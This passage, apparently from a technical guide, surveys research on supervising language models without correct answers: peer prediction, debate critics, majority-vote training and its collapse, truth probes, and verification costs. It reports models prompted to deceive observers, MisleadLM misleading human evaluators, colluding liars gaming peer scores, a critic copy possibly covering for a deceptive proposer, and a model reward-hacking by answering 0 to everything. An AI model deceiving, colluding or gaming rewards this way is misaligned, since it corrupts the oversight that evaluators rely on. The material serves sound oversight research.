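In the main training experiment, the team first made a model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and used SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, as the observer. From the results they built 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct grades recovered less, whether the grades came from SmolLM-135M or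 from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

This is remarkable for an observer about a sixtieth of the respondents' size, which could hardly have answered the questions itself. But three of the four respondents were honest, so an honest answer usually had others that agreed with it. The deceptive model also learned from a fixed set of pairs. It could not try new answers and learn which ones fool the observer, as a model in continuous training could. Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method withstands optimization pressure, but the pressure here was mild.

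Another experiment tested whether the scores could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The honest and deceptive respondents were copies of the same model with different instructions. The deceptive copies were told to give false but extremely convincing answers, and a filter removed any admission that an answer was false. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, presumably because the judge found the lies convincing. Peer prediction still worked when the respondents were more than 100 times the size of the observer, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

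Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the observer to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. This makes the two witnesses' scores easier to tell apart.

The same explanation implies that peer prediction should get worse as the observer improves, and in one test it did. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. The respondents had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

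| Size of observer or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency-based method | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was the best method with the three smallest models. Direct grading was better with models of 1 billion parameters or more, and with the largest observer, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome. This may explain why all the correlations are small, but not why the largest observer's is negative.

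The 7-billion-parameter judge has the best result in the table. So a judge that is competent enough to grade answers should do so, especially as peer prediction takes more computing. But it may be unclear whether a given judge is competent enough. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several observers on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that does best.

Model size alone does not reliably predict how well this works. In another test, the team paired six observers with six respondents and found that the honest copy of a respondent outscored the deceptive copy between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the pairing. The worst result came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters observing one with 7 billion, and one of the best came from the 7-billion-parameter model observing one less than a quarter of its size.

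The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across fields of mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that respondents' beliefs differ less in the sciences, which is closer to what the theorem assumes.

### When the deceivers are in the majority

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction simply rewards answers that resemble most of the others, in which case it would be little better than a vote. They used six respondents, an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different families. Smaller observers again did better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones, even though half of the respondents were lying and the models had less in common.

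In another experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered, with Mistral 7B as the observer. When only one copy was deceptive, it scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the observer, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results with three were mixed. On a different measure, with SmolLM-360M still the observer, a respondent that switched from lying to telling the truth always gained points on average, whatever the others were doing.

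These liars were separate copies following the same instruction, which is probably why their lies were similar. They hadn't agreed on anything, and real collusion could be much worse. In the yes/no example, suppose that both respondents ignore the truth and say yes whenever the question contains an even number of letters, and no otherwise, so that their answers always match. An observer that has noticed the matching in past answers, but not the rule, will raise the probability it gives to one respondent's answer from 0.5 to 1 once it sees the other's. Each respondent then earns ln 2 = 0.69 every time, about ten times the reward for honesty. An observer that had worked out the rule would predict every answer in advance and award nothing, but a weak observer may never work it out.

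In most of the experiments, the researchers prompted the model to deceive. To test something closer to a natural case, Qiu and colleagues used MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people while training to win human approval, and again found that weaker observers coped better. But MisleadLM had learned to fool human evaluators, not peer prediction, and none of the experiments tested a model that understood how the scoring worked and was trying to beat it.

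### A critic who gives the judge one thing to check

Peer prediction leaves the judge out of the argument. Another approach is to give the judge a claim small enough to check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. They chose these tasks because a program can verify the answers.

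A strong model, the proposer, answered each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the judge received only the proposer's defence of its answer. In the debate condition, it also received an assessment from a critic, a second copy of the strong model that examined the answer independently and gave a verdict with reasons.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong answers, let c be the number that the judge rejects, m the number that it accepts by mistake and r the number of right answers that it rejects by mistake. The F1 score for wrong answers is

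2c / (2c + m + r)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong answers and right answers. It penalises a judge that simply accepts everything the proposer says. If half the answers are wrong, such a judge has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 33%.

The table gives the gain from adding the critic. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached the right verdict.

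| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

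The critic helped a lot in three pairings and made no clear difference in two. The judges in the successful pairings didn't need to be able to do the task. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved only 13% of the puzzles itself.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a diagram that branches out from a single root, with n points and a total of s. The total is found by counting, for each point, that point and everything below it, then adding up the counts. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every other point hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program checked only that s was at least n. On its own, the judge ran through the sample cases, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When the critic supplied the correct minimum and a case the program would get wrong, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, found that three points can't have a total below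 5, tried the program's check on a total of 3 and rejected the answer.

Two things separated the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

Second, the judge had to test what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less once they had a critic, and often just summarized its comments. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program treated 0 as a special case and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judges of mathematical proofs described earlier made a similar mistake when they supplied a missing argument and then gave the proof credit for it.

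Longer debates didn't help. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict after reading only the critic's first message as it did after reading the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and some of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. The improvement for Qwen3.5-122B shrank when the judge had a simpler prompt, partly because the original prompt had made the judge too sceptical when there was no critic. The baseline judge also heard a one-sided defence, so the comparison doesn't show how much a critic improves on grading the answer alone.

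A critic's objection helps only if it is relevant to what the judge has to decide. When Elasky and colleagues tried olympiad mathematics with known final answers, models often reached the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. A critic could correctly point out a bad step, and the judge could still reach the wrong verdict on the answer. They suggest grading such solutions against a rubric instead, because a judge could check each item as a separate claim.

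The proposers in this study defended their answers, but nobody had told them to give wrong ones. Against a model that is deliberately lying, a critic has an advantage over peer prediction because the judge doesn't have to trust the critic. A judge that checks properly will accept true objections and reject false ones, whatever the critic's motives. But a critic that is a copy of a deceptive proposer might recognise the lie and say that it agrees, which would leave the judge with no objection to check. Using a different model as the critic makes such cooperation less likely, though that model would still have to be good enough to find the flaw.

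## Rewarding a model for being consistent

A developer can also use a consistency check to train a model. This needs no correct answers, so it could in principle continue even once models can answer questions that no person can. But a check that works as a measurement may stop working as a training target. When a model hasn't been rewarded for consistency, matching answers are some evidence that it has found the right one. Training reinforces whatever makes the answers match, and the easiest way to make them match is to give the same answer every time, regardless of the question.

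### From a vote to a reward

The best-known method is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It turns the self-consistency vote described earlier into a reward. Every response that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

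He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where a round leads if the model adapts fully to its reward. If the winning answer has a share p of the model's responses, its new share is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), which is 2 when β is about 1.44. Suppose a model starts by giving answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. The last column shows what would happen to B if B were correct and the reward came from the true answer.

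| Round | A | B | C | B, rewarded as the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% | 52% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 68% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% | 81% |

Three rounds of voting raise the model's accuracy from 40% to 84% if A is right, but lower it from 35% to 9% if B is right. Real training moves in the same direction in smaller steps. With only a few responses per round, B might win an early vote by luck and get the boost instead.

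Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, argue that the process ends in collapse, where the model always gives the answer that was most likely at the start, right or wrong. Only this answer earns a reward, so each update raises the logarithm of its probability, which can never exceed 0 (the logarithm of 1). They conclude that the logarithm must reach 0. This doesn't follow, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. For example, the sequence 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on never passes 0.6. The conclusion does hold if the same answer keeps winning and every round multiplies its odds by at least some fixed factor above 1, as in the table.

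He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### When agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

If a separate model were trained on each question, each would converge on its own most likely answer. A single model trained on many questions can more easily learn to give the same answer to all of them. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that such a model could fool a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

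Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. They printed two of its responses from step 846. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it again derived the right expression and wrote 0. All the sampled responses agreed, so both earned full reward. Two examples don't show how often this happened, though Rahman and colleagues describe the model as giving 0 whatever the problem.

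The same model had improved at first, and its performance fell only after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its reward kept rising. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tried, only those with extra mathematical pretraining gained from majority voting.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, once using votes as the reward and once using the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes. After agreement reached its maximum, accuracy levelled off too, at around step 125. The table gives accuracy on three sets of problems.

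| Problems | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison, because this kind of training uses the test questions, and a model given the true answers can memorise them. The middle column is also evidence for voting, which nearly tripled accuracy on AIME without access to the correct answers.

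He and colleagues followed the training for longer. On about 17,000 mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on votes at first matched or beat the same model trained on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on other problems fell. Even after extensive tuning, the most stable settings only delayed this collapse until around step 1,000, when the model had seen every problem about four times.

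### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Other teams have also found these early gains. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models for one pass through a set of mathematics problems. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 76.4% to 78.2%, the same score as a standard method that used true answers. The two methods were also within a percentage point of each other on the other two models.

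Training on votes can do more than strengthen each question's most common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result from Zuo and colleagues in which such training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Strengthening the existing majorities would have left that accuracy unchanged, so some wrong majorities must have become right.

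Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch behind each update. The model answers every question with the same parameters, so each question's reward changes its answers to all the others. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the model the same way. If 64 labels in a batch are wrong and each adds an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors add up to a length of only about √64 = 8, compared with 64 if they all point the same way. The useful part of the update, which many questions share, grows in proportion to batch size.

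To test this, they compared the direction of the update under various rewards with its direction under true answers. They measured the match by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, corrected for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the true direction |
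|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| True rewards, some reversed by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| True rewards, some reversed by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, some reversed by length | 31% | −0.13 |

"Reversed by length" means the longest correct responses lost their reward and the shortest incorrect responses gained a reward. With a fifth of the rewards wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that followed a rule nearly destroyed it. The direction under majority voting matched the true direction within the margin of error on all five models tested.

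In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

The comparison leaves out questions on which a model's responses were all right or all wrong, since rewards based on true answers produce no update there. When the responses are all wrong but most of them agree, a vote still reinforces the mistake, so leaving these questions out makes voting look better than it is. The training runs also lasted only about 20 steps and used a single model. Even so, training with true answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500, taken over 64 responses, from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with votes raised it to 77.2%. The gains for single responses were much closer, at 24 percentage points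 with votes and 26 with true answers, because voting had mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would previously have reached by a vote.

This account can also explain the collapse. Most mistakes in mathematics are specific to one problem, so the pushes towards them cancel out. Writing 0 earns a reward on every problem, so once some responses do it, the pushes towards it add up. Wilson and colleagues measured errors over nine consecutive steps and found that they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which might matter over a thousand steps. They expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception.

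They also expect trouble when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, but He and colleagues found that a model trained on votes stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model didn't collapse even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that it memorised a few isolated answers without changing much overall. Majority voting therefore looks safest in short runs or on small sets of questions, with a model whose most common answers are mostly right and whose mistakes have little in common.

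### Looking for truth inside the model

Other researchers have looked for coherence in what a model represents internally, instead of in the answers it writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search. For each yes/no question, they fed a model the question followed by "yes" and the question followed by "no", and recorded its internal activity each time. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity and gives a probability that the statement is true. If p₊ is the probability for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version, the probe learns to minimise

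(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes violations of the negation rule, but a forecaster can satisfy that rule by always answering 50%. The second term penalizes that strategy. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, although it was trained without correct answers. But swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can't be used to distinguish "true" from "false" without further help.

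*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raised a deeper objection, that truth is only one of many properties that obey the negation rule. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe can treat "yes" as the correct answer when the question has the property and "no" when it doesn't. That probe gives opposite verdicts on each pair with full confidence, so its loss is zero. In one experiment, the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" to each question at random, and the probes often learned to detect which word had been added. In another, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to detect her opinion instead of the truth.

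### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than opposite answers to opposite questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together and then trains the model on them. It gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The model predicts each example's label from all the other labelled examples, and P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the labels in the set. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break a logical rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The number α sets the balance between the two. Without the rules, a set in which every label is "true" would score well because its labels are very easy to predict.

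There are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the program searches. It starts with a few random labels, picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and fixes any labels that break the rules. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. When the score falls by 1, the program keeps the change 61% of the time if T is 2 but only 14% of the time if T is 0.5, so the search can escape a bad start and settle down later. The model doesn't change during the search, so unlike a model trained on votes, it can't change the target by changing how it answers.

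Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the benchmarks' own labels, and better than training on crowd workers' labels, on tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outperformed a version trained with human labels.

These results show that on these tasks, the most coherent labelling the search could find was close to the correct one, but they don't answer Farquhar's objection in general. Wen and colleagues found that the method did no better than chance when the "right" label was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out. The more worrying case is one where a wrong concept, such as what most people believe, stands out more than the truth.

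Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy because they contain no property more prominent than truth, have balanced numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these features, and no method they tried worked reliably on any of the three. Combining several methods, or adding training on easier questions with known answers, helped only partly.

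### Safeguards

The simplest protection is a set of held-out questions with known answers. In He and colleagues' runs, someone watching only the reward would have seen what looked like steady progress, but held-out accuracy showed the collapse. Stopping when held-out accuracy peaked would have kept the early gains. He and colleagues also propose using the step at which a model collapses as an efficient way to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers, and they say this step can be measured without true answers. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and checking that requires comparing the rewards with the true answers.

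When the correct answers aren't known, a developer can keep some consistency rules out of training and use them only for testing. The evidence for this comes from forecasting, where ArbitrageForecaster adjusted its forecasts to follow one rule and made them less consistent with another. Testing on a rule kept out of training can reveal that kind of damage, but not a mistake that satisfies both rules. The rule also stops being an independent test once the developer trains on it.

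Some teams have changed the reward. Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of questions on which nearly all the responses agreed, and also refined the voting. Together, the changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the three sets of problems from 51.6% to 53.8%, so the gain can't all be attributed to the weighting. Zhang and colleagues rewarded responses whose intermediate steps already pointed to their final answer. Their rewards stayed accurate for longer than majority votes did, but final accuracy on MATH-500 was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher. This reward should discourage a model from working towards 68.4 and then writing 0, but a response whose steps pointed to 0 from the start would still be rewarded. Peer prediction scores have an advantage here because an answer that an observer already expects earns nothing.

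A reward that depends on the question is harder to cheat. He and colleagues tried this with number puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Around training step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model exploited its own checking, but they recovered and the model kept improving. This worked for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Unless the smaller model had already learned to follow instructions, though, it succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

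Preparing a model before this training can also help. Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on 43,500 worked solutions that included the full reasoning. The model then improved when trained with majority voting, and improved more if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text beforehand. It did not improve if it had been taught only the final solutions.

None of these teams tested mixing a few true answers into a majority-vote reward. The nearest evidence is another experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who replaced some of the true answers in a training set with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models working on graph puzzles, began to do worse at 50%. So some models can improve even when only a minority of the answers are true.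 But these labels stayed fixed during training, so a model could not earn a reward by writing 0 every time, as it can when the missing labels come from its own votes.

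## Counting the cost and testing the method before relying on it

Nearly every method described so far requires more resources than a single grade, such as extra answers, extra verdicts or an expert's time. Before choosing one of these methods, a judge should ask what plain grading could achieve with the same resources.

### Calls, computing and questions

Grading m models on n questions takes one call per answer, or nm calls. Comparing every pair of models on every question takes nm(m − 1)/2 calls. For 12 models and 492 questions, that is 5,904 grades or 32,472 comparisons.

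A Bradley-Terry ranking doesn't need every pair, so Remeli and Hardt sampled pairs at random on their larger benchmarks. The table shows three of their tests with gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

| Benchmark | Models and questions | Grades | All possible comparisons | Comparisons used | Pairs misordered by grading | Pairs misordered by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 and 492 | 5,904 | 32,472 | all | 4.5% | 6% |
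| GSM8K | 27 and 1,318 | 35,586 | 462,618 | about 100,000 | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| SimpleQA | 11 and 500 | 5,500 | 27,500 | about 10,000 | 38% | 20% |

On GSM8K, about 22% of the comparisons were enough for a good ranking. When Remeli and Hardt put back 14 models that they had left out for being too close to others in accuracy, the rank correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But grading did better on GSM8K with about a third as many calls. The extra calls for comparison helped only on SimpleQA, where the judge could hardly answer any of the questions. Comparison also takes more compute than the number of calls suggests, because the judge reads two answers in each call. Running both orders doubles the number of calls.

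Comparing two answers to a single question takes one judgment, while grading each takes two. With ten answers, grading takes ten judgments, but comparing every pair takes 45.

With two respondents, peer prediction and grading take similar amounts of compute per respondent. By Qiu and colleagues' figures, a peer prediction run on 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter respondents and a 7-billion-parameter observer takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, or 10 to 40 per respondent. Grading one such respondent with a judge of the observer's size takes 10 to 30. The gap widens with more respondents, because n respondents and k observers need n²k peer prediction rounds per question. With one observer, going from two respondents to six triples the number of grades but raises the number of rounds from 4 to 36. The 1,500 respondents and 1,500 observers in the earlier example of the honesty theorem would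 need over 3 billion rounds per question.

Rule-based checks require someone to generate related questions, verify them and get an answer to each. Paleka and colleagues collected over 500 questions from forecasting sites, but only 242 passed verification. The team also reviewed generated questions by hand to improve the prompts. Most of that work is done only once, because every forecaster can answer the same questions, but each new forecaster's answers have to be paid for. Testing one forecaster on ten rules, with 500 sets of questions per rule and two to four forecasts per set, takes 15,000 forecasts. Because of the cost, the team tested OpenAI's o1-preview on only 50 sets per rule. A judge with a small budget could start with the rule for conditional probabilities, which tracked accuracy best on the forecasting-site questions and takes only 1,500 forecasts.

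### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method can look efficient if the comparison leaves out some of the computation it uses. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two uses of computation: generating more solutions and taking a vote, or having a model write an assessment of each solution. With the same number of solutions, the written assessments gave better results, and they matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions.

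Singhi and colleagues then counted the assessments too. If an assessment is λ times as long as a solution, S solutions with V assessments each cost

S(1 + λV)

With λ = 2 and 32 assessments, one assessed solution takes as much compute as 65 plain ones. When both methods had the same small compute budget, voting did better. Assessment needed 8 times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 128 mathematics problems. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and assessment helped most on hard problems, so someone with a large compute budget and hard problems might still prefer assessment. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a grader that needs less compute because it scores a solution in a single pass without writing anything.

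*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, November 2026) found no clear difference in accuracy between checking a solution's steps and voting among several answers. The step-checking system rewrites a solution as separate steps, has model judges examine each one, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 science questions from GPQA, it wrote about 45,000 tokens per question, roughly as many as eight ordinary answers. The researchers therefore compared it with a vote among eight answers, which gave no answer when too few agreed. Each method answered 35% of the time. The certified answers were right 87.6% of the time and the voted ones 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to 18.5 points.

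The result could depend on how tokens are counted. The step-by-step system also reads a lot of text, and if input tokens count as much as output tokens, it uses as many tokens as 19 ordinary answers instead of eight. A vote among 30 ordinary answers, which used 1.57 times the system's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a diagnostic test on 100 problems to see why the system declined. Twelve ended in technical errors. In 52 of the other 88, the system never produced a valid list of steps, so no judge saw the solution. Counting these cases as rejections overstates the judges' caution.

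*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, for picking the top items from a list, correcting a cheap judge's bias was better value than paying for a frontier model. But the frontier model found all of the top items for about $0.42. At such prices, an expert's time will often cost more than the judge's calls.

### What a false alarm costs

In the financial test by Zhang and colleagues, the consistency check raised about two false alarms for every error it caught. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, reviewing all 2,378 flagged answers would take about 400 hours, or half an hour per error found. Reviewing answers at random would take almost two hours per error, and reviewing only the answers that passed the check would take almost three.

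At these rates, if the expert always spots an error, reviewing a flagged answer is worth the money when a missed error costs more than three reviews. Reviewing an answer that passed is worth it only when a missed error costs more than 17 reviews.

### A labelled test

All of these figures come from other people's questions and models. Before relying on a method, a judge should measure the same rates on a sample of the actual work:

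1. Draw answers at random from the kind the system will produce in use. Have experts mark each one right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Have the judge grade every answer. Record how often it accepts right answers (t) and wrong ones (f).
3. Run the consistency check on the same answers and record how often right and wrong ones pass. These rates already include the judge's misreadings, so there is no need to measure those separately.
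4. Look at the wrong answers that passed. If the second answer repeated the mistake, the judge needs a different source of second answers. If the second answer was different and the judge overlooked the conflict, the judge needs better instructions.
5. Add up what each method cost, including failed runs, and spend any difference on the cheaper one, for example on repeated grades. Then compare the results.

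The difficulty is finding enough wrong answers. If w of the labelled answers are wrong and a share p of those pass, the 95% margin of error on p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/w)

At the 8.7% error rate in the financial test, 500 labelled answers contain about 43 wrong ones. If 60% of those pass, the margin is 15 points, so the true rate could be from 45% to 75%. With 2,000 labels there are about 174 wrong answers, and the margin falls to 7 points. At ten minutes each, those labels would take over 300 hours. The rate for right answers is much easier to measure, since even 500 labels are enough to measure it to within 2 or 3 points. Answers to several rewordings of one question don't count as separate answers here.

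Both t and f remain valid when the share of right answers changes, provided the judge still treats right and wrong answers as before. Even then, the share of accepted answers that are right does not carry over. Rates measured on one model's answers may also not hold for another's, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same rates for several models needs a justification.

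With t and f in hand, a judge can also correct its estimate of a model's overall accuracy. If it accepts a share q of the answers, the corrected estimate is

(q − f)/(t − f)

Suppose t is 0.9 and f is 0.3. A judge that accepts 66% of a model's answers should conclude that about 60% are right.

But the labels alone may give a more precise estimate than the corrected grades. With 200 labels and an unlimited number of grades, the margin on that 60% is about 9 points. If the expert instead reports the share of right answers among the 200, the margin is 7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the corrected grades are more precise. For a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its formula requires an accuracy of at least 85%, even in the most favorable case. None of seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.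 On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### What disagreement shows without labels

We can learn some things about graders without any labels. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers right or wrong and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one of them is mistaken, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. At least one grader has therefore made 15 or more, which means they can't both be more than 85% accurate.

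If they agree on all 100, nothing follows. Both could be right every time or wrong every time.

The bound is more useful when one grader's error rate is known. If a labelled test has shown that this grader makes about 5 mistakes per 100 such answers, the other must have made about 25 or more.

With more than two possible verdicts, a computer can work out the bounds by linear programming, which finds whether any numbers satisfy a set of linear constraints. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses it to build an alarm for graders, extending an approach that *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) applied to two verdicts. The program needs only the number of times each grader gave each verdict. For every possible answer key, it works out how many of each grader's verdicts could be right. If no key allows all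 the graders to reach a required accuracy, the alarm goes off.

Corrada-Emmanuel's example has 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. A panel of the benchmark's authors preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3.

Suppose each grader is right on more than two-thirds of the cases of each kind. GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, so the key can have at most 5 cases where the first is better. GPT-4 called only 3 ties, so the key can have at most 4. The panel chose the second answer only 10 times, so the key can have at most 14 cases where the second is better. That allows at most 23 cases, but there are 25, so at least one grader is right on no more than two-thirds of the cases of some kind.

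Corrada-Emmanuel reports a lower threshold, with any requirement above 46% setting off the alarm. This appears to be a mistake, because GPT-4 and the panel could both be right on at least two-thirds of each kind of case. For example, the answer key could have 6 cases where the first answer is better, 15 where the second is better and 4 ties. GPT-4 could then be right on 4, 15 and 3 of these, and the panel on 5, 10 and 4.

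The alarm can't show which grader is at fault. It also assumes that a correct answer key exists, which is doubtful for matters of taste. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Counts alone can also hide disagreement. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), two graders could give each verdict equally often and still disagree on every case. When the individual verdicts are available, it is worth comparing those too.

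### Combining a grade with a check

A judge who uses both a grade and a consistency check can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the grade and the check result are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. The judge can test this on the labelled sample.

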